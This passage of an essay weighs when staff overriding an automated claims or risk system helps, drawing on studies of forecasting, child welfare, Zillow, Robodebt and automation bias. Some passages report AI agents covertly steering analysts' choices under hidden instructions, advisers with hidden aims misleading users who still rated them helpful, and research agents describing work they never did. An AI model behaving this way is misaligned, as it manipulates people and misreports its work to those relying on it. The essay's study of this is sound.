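The researchers found two mistakes that together account for this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two sources as independent, although both relied largely on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI's help, but treating the sources as independent can make a person less accurate with help than without it.

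The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make in a claims office. Suppose 10% of claims of a certain kind are fraudulent, and an altered invoice is six times as likely to accompany a fraudulent claim as an honest one. The machine detects an alteration and correctly raises the probability of fraud from 10% to 40%. Because this is below the 50% threshold for refusal, it recommends paying. The clerk correctly judges how strongly the alteration suggests fraud, but she treats it as new evidence when the machine's estimate already includes it, and multiplies the odds by six again. This raises her estimate to 80%, and she refuses the claim.

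A clerk therefore needs to know which facts the machine used before she overrides it. If each proposal came with a list of the machine's inputs, she could see that it used the invoice but not her phone call to the plumber. She may still give the call too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly.

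### Overrides that helped

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a faulty risk-scoring system at a child-welfare service. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the service's call workers, who were given risk scores to help them decide which reports needed a closer look. The system miscalculated some of the information about families' earlier contact with the service, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. Gupta (2020) explains in *Research summary* that the workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. They often called for a closer look at a family even when the displayed score was low.

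They could do this because they had the correct history in the service's own records and long experience of screening calls without a score. After the system was introduced, a larger share of the families they picked out went on to receive services. That is encouraging, but the service itself decides who receives help, so the increase is not a fully independent check on the workers' judgement.

A faulty input is a broken leg in Meehl's sense. The clerk knows the correct value of something the machine has wrong, and in such cases the machine's decision may well be wrong more than half the time. She can notice that the machine has recorded a £900 boiler as a £90,000 one without being a better judge of fraud than it is.

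Sales forecasting provides more evidence, because many companies let staff adjust a statistical forecast and then find out how much they sold. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent of the one-half rule is that an adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the forecast's error. If the model forecasts sales of 1,000 boxes and the company sells 900, cutting the forecast to 850 halves the error, but cutting it to 750 increases it.

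In a 2021 case study, Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin examined managers' adjustments to forecasts at a British pharmaceutical company. According to Feddersen, large cuts made the forecasts more accurate, whereas increases, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. A small change in the right direction almost always helps, so if small increases reduced accuracy, managers were probably raising forecasts that were already too high more often than ones that were too low.

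The difference between large and small adjustments makes sense if people usually have a definite reason for a large one. A manager who cuts a forecast by half may have heard that a supplier has run out of an ingredient. One who adds 2% may be seeing a pattern in random ups and downs, as the managers in this case often did. Feddersen points out that people can also adjust a forecast simply to show that somebody has reviewed it. In an earlier series of studies at a British healthcare company, staff were good at picking out the forecasts that needed changing, and large adjustments again helped more often than small ones. Their adjustments improved accuracy overall, though they tended to be optimistic.

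The forecaster's knowledge also matters. In a study that Feddersen reviews, people who knew the particular products made significantly more accurate forecasts, but those with only a general knowledge of the industry did not. In the five companies where experts and models were about equally accurate, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 25% of the variation that the models had failed to explain, which means that the experts and models made partly different errors.

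The overrides that helped in these studies mostly rested on specific information, such as a family's true history or knowledge of a particular product, while the harmful ones more often rested on a general impression. The evidence is too thin to treat this as a general rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing the research on courts, also find little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse. Still, the pattern suggests that an office testing its own staff should record the basis for each override.

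### Running the test at work

Whenever a clerk overrides the machine, she should record her reason before anyone knows how the claim turned out. A menu of five or six reasons makes the entries easy to count, and a line of free text should name the fact she relied on and where she found it. "Seemed suspicious" is a legitimate entry. If the form discourages it, clerks will make up better-sounding reasons, and the office won't be able to learn how often their suspicions are right.

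Later, investigators should establish which of these claims were fraudulent, again without knowing what the machine or the clerk decided. To find out whether overrides that block loans were right, a lender has to make a random share of those loans anyway.

At the imaginary insurer, a year of 10,000 claims might produce 600 overrides:

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Machine was wrong | Share | Effect on errors |
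|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine had a wrong or missing document | 80 | 64 | 80% | 48 fewer |
| The clerk learned something by phone or on a visit | 120 | 78 | 65% | 36 fewer |
| The claimant's story seemed odd | 250 | 50 | 20% | 150 more |
| "Disagree", with no further reason | 150 | 30 | 20% | 90 more |
| All overrides | 600 | 222 | 37% | 156 more |

Taken together, the overrides raise errors from 500 to 656, but allowing only the first two kinds would reduce errors to 416, fewer than the machine makes alone. A manager who saw only the bottom row would abolish all overrides and miss that improvement. The clerks did know things the machine didn't, even though their overrides did harm overall.

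The office should also count overrides that turn refusals into payments separately from those that turn payments into refusals, and apply its own weights to the two kinds of error. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, a reason that is right only 20% of the time is enough to justify paying a claim that the machine would refuse, but far from enough to justify refusing one that it would pay. The office should put overrides that rest on a different view of what the claimant deserves in a separate category and send them to whoever sets the policy, instead of counting them as right or wrong.

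Comparing individual clerks takes more data than most managers expect. If a clerk is right in 12 of her 20 overrides, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so she may be doing harm. A manager needs roughly 200 overrides to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 50%. Few clerks will make that many in a year, but the office can quickly collect that many for a common override reason by pooling everyone's entries. So it usually makes sense to evaluate the reasons for overrides before evaluating individual clerks.

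When the office does compare clerks, it should assign claims to them at random. Otherwise, the clerk who gets the strangest files will look best or worst for that reason alone. It should also identify the apparently good clerks from one half of the year and check them against the other half, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges, because in any group of thirty clerks someone will have done well by luck.

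Scoring overrides one at a time leaves out some of their effects, such as the hours clerks spend looking for reasons to disagree. An experiment can include them. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how merchants' power to overrule a data-driven tool affected profit at a car-parts retailer. The insurer could allow overrides on a random half of its claims for three months, let the machine's decisions stand on the other half, and compare the total cost of errors and staff time. It should exclude claims where a wrongful refusal would do serious harm before anyone could correct it.

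Once the office starts to restrict overrides, clerks will learn which reasons it accepts. A clerk who feels sure that a claimant is lying may then tick "wrong or missing document". The office can guard against this by asking her to attach the document and by checking a few entries each month. It also has to keep its promise not to use overrides against clerks in job decisions, at least during the test, or they will record the reasons that make them look most skilled.

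If overrides made for one kind of reason keep proving right, the office should try to give the machine the same information. For example, if clerks repeatedly approve honest claims that the machine would have rejected, because they know which streets have flooded, the office can add the water company's list of burst mains to the machine's inputs. The clerks should then stop overriding for that reason, because the machine's decisions will already take the flooding into account.

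## Looking for failures that past records do not show

Giving the machine a list of burst mains solves a problem the clerks already know about. Some of them worry more about next winter, when they expect a kind of claim that appears nowhere in the insurer's records. A good score on past claims can't reassure them, because the test claims came from those same records.

Their argument has four premises:

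1. Claims will arrive under conditions that the test did not contain.
2. The machine will do badly on those claims.
3. Experienced staff will notice that something is different and do better.
4. The harm they prevent will outweigh the machine's advantage on ordinary claims.

If all four are true, the insurer should keep a human in the loop even though the machine does better in every comparison on past claims. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

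### How much a test can miss

New conditions will almost certainly turn up, but many of them are just rare. If a kind of claim makes up a share *p* of all claims, the chance that a random test of *n* claims contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So if the insurer tests 2,200 claims and none involves a houseboat, houseboats probably account for less than 0.14% of its claims, or 14 a year. Suppose the machine gets all 14 wrong and the clerks would get them all right. If the machine makes 200 fewer errors than the clerks on all other claims, the insurer still gains by delegating, unless a houseboat mistake is more than 14 times as bad as an ordinary one.

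There may be many such rare kinds, however. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates their combined share of claims from the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the test. If 44 of the 2,200 claims were the only ones of their kind, about 2% of next year's claims, or 200, will be of kinds that the test missed. The estimate depends on how finely the clerks sort claims into kinds, but it gives both sides a specific figure to discuss.

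Both calculations assume that next year's claims will come from the same mix as last year's. That mix can change, and delegation can itself change it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission which learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Similarly, the insurer's records come from years when clerks telephoned claimants, and some people may have decided against making a false claim because they expected the call.

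### When the cases change

*Distribution shift* is a change in the cases or the world that makes a machine's past accuracy a poor guide to its present accuracy. Using the machine in a new place can be enough to cause it. The Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score used in American courts, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The cut-offs for detention were therefore badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people.

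The same thing could happen to an insurer that bought a fraud model built on claims of which 10% were fraudulent, and used it on a line of business where only 1% are. If fraudulent and honest claims otherwise look the same in both places, the model's odds of fraud are 11 times too high. When its estimate is 90%, the true chance of fraud is about 45%. An insurer that refused claims rated above 90% would turn away many honest people while believing it was being cautious.

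A supplier's own test may not reveal a tool's failures. In 2017 Epic, an American healthcare technology company, released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool missed two thirds of cases.

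A well-known business example is Zillow, an American property website that began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell. By February 2021 it appeared to have strong evidence that its prices were right. When owners turned down its offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%, according to a company statement quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investors filed against Zillow.

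Eight months later, Zillow announced it was closing the programme. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. In its results for the quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter. It also planned to cut about 25% of its workforce. Its chief executive said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

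The 1% figure covered only the owners who turned down Zillow's offers. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the houses Zillow bought would tend to be those it had overvalued. If the figure was an average, large errors in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. Zillow had also compiled its record while prices were rising, which hides overpayment because a house bought for too much may soon be worth what it cost. The company acknowledged at the time that rising prices explained much of its improved results in late 2020 and early 2021.

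An experienced estate agent could have raised all of these points before the losses. But Zillow already employed people with that kind of experience, and the investors blame decisions that people made.

### A wrong rule applied to everyone

Zillow's method may have worked until conditions changed. Other systems make wrong decisions from the start, but the records don't show it because nobody has checked those decisions independently.

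In 2013 the Netherlands deployed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues report that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions were based on incorrect data, but the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how simple the fault can be. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, it spread their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and was entitled to full support. The scheme would then calculate a debt she did not owe, even though it had her annual income right. Anyone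 who had worked in a benefits office would know that many claimants work for only part of the year.

Such a rule can look successful for a long time. If an agency counts every undisputed debt as correct, its recorded accuracy rises when people are too frightened or confused to appeal. The random sample that the insurer gives its investigators should therefore include undisputed refusals.

A person can also apply a wrong rule, but a clerk who handles 1,000 claims a year applies it to only 1,000 people, and a colleague may notice that she decides differently from everyone else. When one machine handles all 10,000 claims, it applies the wrong rule to all of them, and the office has nobody to compare it with.

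### People who adapt to the machine

Once people know what a machine rewards, some change their behaviour. Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement, and borrowers open shop credit cards to raise their credit scores without becoming better at repaying loans. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys in the United States would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Wang and colleagues point out that a patient whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so the score would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys. Critics foresaw this problem, and it was one of the reasons the proposal was rejected. The score was never used, so the case doesn't show how many patients would have behaved this way.

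The effect on the insurer could be large. Suppose 500 of its claims are fraudulent and the machine catches 400 of them, or 80%, mostly by spotting invoices that don't match the repair. If the people behind 300 of the 500 learn to produce matching invoices, and the machine catches only 10% of those claims but still catches 80% of the other 200, it will catch 190 in all, or 38%. In a test on the old claims that the insurer saved, it would still catch 80%.

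Fraudsters can fool clerks too, especially a clerk who always believes a tearful caller, but they may get a different clerk next time. A trick that works on the machine keeps working until someone changes the machine. Staff who talk to claimants may also be the first to notice that several people have told the same story in the same words.

### One fault in every case

Two offices can expect the same number of errors and still face very different risks. Suppose a new policy clause on subletting affects 300 claims, which could go to ten clerks handling 30 each or to one machine handling them all. Each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading the clause, and so does the machine. Either way, the insurer can expect 30 wrong decisions. But the machine has a 10% chance of getting all 300 wrong, while the chance that four or more clerks misread the clause, producing at least 120 wrong decisions, is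 only about 1.3% if they make their mistakes independently. If they all learned the clause from the same faulty training course, they offer no more protection than the machine.

Replacing the machine, or buying another to check it, may help less than the insurer expects, because different AI models often share faults. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four versions, which differed in details but needed the same skill. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, but only 11 in 324 attempts at the other three combined. *CogGym* (2026), which compares the judgements of models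 and people in published experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments.

A shared fault is easier to correct, because the office can fix it everywhere at once. If the machine misread the subletting clause, the insurer can repair the machine and rerun all 300 claims in a few minutes, whereas it would have to look for the clerks' mistakes one by one. So the danger depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault and on whether the office can still undo the decisions.

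### What an average hides

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to find failures that ordinary accuracy scores do not show. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four versions, so one wrong answer in 16 meant failure. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

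The score fell partly because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because the errors were concentrated in a few questions that the model got wrong almost every time. Asking the same question again would therefore rarely have exposed a mistake.

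Asking a similar question wouldn't reveal the failure either. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families that caused any trouble did so in only one of their four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly on every attempt. An insurer that tries three storm claims and gets three good decisions can't assume that the fourth decision will be good too.

These percentages would be a poor estimate of the error rate in a claims office. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The models also worked without tools. The results are more relevant to photographs of a damaged kitchen than to a typed form.

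The same thing can happen with the insurer's 5% error rate. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 claims come from residents of converted buildings, and the machine gets 120 of those wrong, or 60%. If it also gets 380 of the other 9,800 wrong, just under 4%, its overall error rate is still 5%. The residents would have good reason to complain, even though the manager would be correct to call the machine 95% accurate.

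### Arguments against whole classes of delegation

Wang and colleagues think each office shouldn't have to discover these problems for itself. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones to study, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and life insurance. They checked each tool against seven objections, including distribution shift, gaming, the difficulty of measuring what an organisation cares about, the limits to predicting people's lives, and the resources needed to provide a proper appeal. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases.

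They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can show how it has avoided these flaws. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which critics must show harm after the system is in use. The demand is reasonable because the developer knows far more about the tool than the people it will affect.

The argument is weaker as a reason to let a person decide. The researchers picked prominent tools with serious consequences, and much of their evidence is partial or circumstantial. A human interviewer also has to predict how well an applicant will do the job, and may be wrong about what makes a good employee. Wang and colleagues recognise that human judgement is costly, inconsistent and biased, and the alternatives they suggest include simple published rules and partial lotteries. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available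 alternative is worse. Their definition doesn't strictly cover the insurer's fraud model, because any fraud has already happened when the claim arrives. Distribution shift and gaming can still affect that model.

More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

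Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on research directions that scientists at American national laboratories had proposed. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that when recent models tried to invent a new training method, their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement achieved by a method that human researchers had devised.

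Xuan (2026) reports contrary evidence from *REE*, a set of 100 open-ended research problems. Two leading agents beat established expert solutions 86% and 81% of the time. The agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution, and the benchmark scored the result against the experts'. The scientists who proposed the follow-up papers had no common scale like this. So the gap may depend more on whether anyone can reliably score the result than on how creative the task is.

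Claims work includes tasks of both kinds. A computer can check whether an invoice adds up, but there may never be a definite answer to whether a claimant exaggerated the value of a lost necklace. On questions of the second kind, neither the machine's record nor the clerks' deserves much trust. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, so they are not defending existing arrangements for their own sake.

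### Would people have done better?

The staff's argument holds only if the machine fails in new conditions and people would do better in them, but people are often unreliable even in familiar conditions. Kelly and colleagues tested each candidate question on four people before choosing the final set. The average person answered 80% of the candidate questions correctly and 91% of those the researchers kept, even though they kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. The best models scored above 91% on a single try.

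However, people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. A clerk may therefore notice something in a photograph that the machine has missed, even if she makes more mistakes overall.

Staff may also be poor judges of where a machine will fail. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019) reports experiments in which people and an AI shared a classification task. Together they did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which items to pass to the people, but not when the people chose which to pass to the AI. Algorithm aversion did not explain the people's poor choices. Experienced clerks may choose better than the participants did, but the insurer should check this before relying on it.

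The famous failures are weaker evidence for keeping a human in the loop than they seem, because several of them already had people in the process.

| Case | Who was in the process | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Analysts who adjusted the offers, and managers who allegedly raised them | A limit on buying until resales confirmed the prices |
| Public Safety Assessment | Judges, who made the decisions | Cut-offs based on local reoffending rates |
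| Epic's sepsis tool | Doctors and nurses, who received the warnings | A test on each hospital's own patients |
| Dutch welfare fraud | Officials who handled the accusations | Correct data and a working appeal |
| Robodebt | Far fewer staff checks than before automation | Someone with the power to stop the averaging |
| Kidney score | People who examined the proposal and rejected it | Nothing more, since they caught the problem in time |

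Zillow is the most surprising of these. Investors who sued the company said in their complaint that pricing experts adjusted the computer's first estimate before Zillow made an offer. They alleged that managers then went further under Project Ketchup, a plan to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. According to a court's summary of the allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, which would be $28,000 on a $400,000 house. Newspaper reporting quoted in the complaint said Zillow aimed for a profit of no more than 2%, or $8,000 on the same house.

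If the investors are right, people's overrides helped cause the losses, and the company might have lost less if people had overridden the system less often. The courts have not settled this. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that lets the investors sue as a group, and Zillow (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. Both explanations could be partly true, since an inflated offer does the most damage when prices stop rising.

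Robodebt supports the staff's position much better. Officials had previously checked many apparent overpayments, and automation removed most of that work. Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, made most of its findings without any employee involved. In both places, an experienced official could have explained in a sentence or two why an accusation was wrong. But she would also have needed the power to stop the system, because a clerk with 40 seconds per case and no authority over the rule could have approved thousands of debts that people did not owe.

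Another problem with the objection "it has never seen this" is that it applies to every machine on every day, because tomorrow's cases are always new in some respect. It applies equally to a newly hired clerk, and to an experienced one when the law changes. No test could ever answer the objection, so it can't help the insurer choose between a machine and a clerk.

### Telling knowledge from unease

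A clerk who knows something about unseen conditions can usually name one. She can also estimate how often it will occur and explain what a person would do differently. Suppose that she tells the manager: "The council is replacing the boilers on one estate. Its contractor puts the same reference number on every invoice, and the machine treats repeated numbers as a sign of forgery. We'll get about 60 of these claims, and I would ring the council." If the machine would get 80% of them wrong and a clerk who rings the council only 10%, human decisions would prevent

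60 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 42 errors.

The manager can find out whether she is right before the winter by making up 20 such claims and running them through the machine. If it refuses most of them, he can have it repaired or send claims from that estate to a clerk. Neither remedy requires anyone to approve the other 9,940 claims.

Made-up cases can contain conditions that the records lack. The office can also borrow the method of *Humanity's First Exam*. It can take 50 claims whose correct answers it knows, write three more versions of each with a different name, date format or order of events, and run every version several times. If a change that shouldn't matter turns a payment into a refusal, the office has found a fault that its average accuracy would have hidden. Such tests won't reveal conditions that nobody has thought of, so the office will have to keep sampling decisions after the machine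 goes live.

Some experienced people sense trouble before they can explain it, so a clerk who can't name a condition may still know something. The manager could ask her to look through a large pile of old claims, without seeing the machine's decisions, and mark the 200 on which she most expects it to fail. If the machine is wrong on 5% of claims, 200 picked at random would include about 10 errors. If her 200 include 30, her unease helps predict errors, and the office should try to work out what those claims have in common. If they include 11, the office has little reason to act on her unease, at least on the kinds of claim it has seen so far.

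What a person would do differently matters most in a great shock, such as a pandemic or a collapse in house prices. Nobody can say how often these will happen, and clerks may have no more experience of them than the machine. If clerks would investigate each claim in a way the machine can't, that is a reason to keep enough trained staff to do it. If they would instead stop refusing claims until the office understood what was happening, one manager with an off switch could do the same.

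## Checking whether a reviewer would catch the machine's errors

Suppose the clerks are right that the machine will refuse honest claims next winter. A clerk who must approve every decision helps those claimants only if she looks at the file properly, realises that the refusal is wrong and reverses it. If the machine wrongly refuses 100 people, and she looks properly at 60 of their files, spots the mistake in half of those and acts on 80% of the mistakes she spots, she reverses 24 refusals and approves the other 76.

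The clerk's *catch rate*, the share of the machine's errors that she corrects, is 24%. An office that keeps a human in the loop as a safeguard relies on this rate, even if no one has measured it. The office can't infer it from her record on claims she decided alone, because checking answers all day is a different job from working them out.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people who are given that job. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about factories that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator ends up watching the system and taking over when it fails.

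An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without practice, and automation has removed the practice. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

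Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

In another of Bainbridge's ironies, a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing the job well. She calls this "an impossible task" if the machine weighs more facts than a person can, and more exactly, because the person can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

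A claims clerk has some advantages over Bainbridge's operators, because she can go back to the original documents and has time to make phone calls before she decides. She can check whether the machine read an invoice correctly, but she can't check the machine's 92% estimate of the chance of fraud in the same way if that number reflects patterns in thousands of other claims.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If claims reviewers behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as the machine improves. Suppose clerks catch 60% of the errors when the machine makes 500 a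 year, and 40% when it makes 100. The improved machine still leaves fewer uncorrected errors, 60 instead of 200, but the clerks now read 250 claims for each error they catch, up from 33.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Recent evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can lose some skill quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

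Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The clinics did many more examinations in the second period, and the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study also measured how well doctors did without the machine, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two are related, though, because a doctor has to spot a growth unaided if the AI has missed it.

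The problem may be worse for new staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never acquire the knowledge they need to oversee the agent. A clerk who joins the insurer after it starts using the machine may spend years confirming the machine's decisions without making any of their own.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The insurer could have clerks decide a random tenth of claims without seeing the machine's proposal. The clerks would have to do the full work on 1,000 claims a year, but their decisions would also provide fresh data for comparing them with the machine. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An office that counts on automation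 to cut its training budget may therefore not get that saving.

### When the machine answers first

A skilled, alert clerk can still approve a wrong refusal because the machine has recommended it. This automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the clerk fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong recommendation even though the file contains evidence against it. Anchoring makes errors of commission more likely, because someone who sees an answer before forming an opinion tends to adjust that answer instead of working out her own.

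In the October 2026 trial at Anthropic, 50 analysts mostly chose whatever the AI agent favoured, which shows how strong this pull can be. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. They worked with Anthropic's coding agent on data from a fictional farming cooperative, whose board had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, but according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), it hadn't said how to measure productivity.

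The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could reach a recommendation:

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms to cover | Those that had enrolled | The whole membership |
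| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to production |

Each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they also told it not to misrepresent the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

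On the four analytical choices, participants picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

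In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant never took a position or asked about alternatives. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, yet 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager will therefore learn little by asking clerks whether they exercise independent judgement.

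The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted that recommendation by 17 percentage points, but with only 50 participants, a gap that large could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Its four earlier leans, however, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the agent influenced the result mainly through the earlier steps. But Herdağdelen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, which makes it weaker evidence than the tests in their registered plan. They registered that plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

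Agents don't normally receive secret orders to take a side, but they may still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without such orders, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An office where everyone uses the same agent could therefore mistake the agent's habits for agreement among its staff.

The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task relatively low-stakes and fairly neutral in its values, and expects people to be harder to influence on tasks that matter more to them. A clerk deciding whether a family gets a new boiler may care more about her decision than an analyst does about an invented cooperative, but she also has 9,999 other claims to handle.

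For the insurer, the trial's main limitation is that both options were defensible, so the analysts had no error to catch and the trial can't provide a catch rate. Analysts who used the agent do seem to have made few serious mistakes. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of their analyses, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and a median time of 65 minutes instead of 90. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

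Other experiments have used tasks with better and worse answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. It gave 233 people financial or emotional decisions with one good option and three worse ones, and let them consult an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold, yet about three-quarters or more of the people they misled still called them helpful. Unlike an ordinary fraud model, these advisers were designed to mislead, and the participants were not professionals checking a file. Even so, the result suggests that reviewers' satisfaction with a machine is not good evidence that they would notice its errors.

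Expertise may help reviewers catch the machine's errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test from a large company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but they finished less of the test. An insurer that wants its clerks to check this way has to accept that they will work more slowly.

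### When the combination does worse

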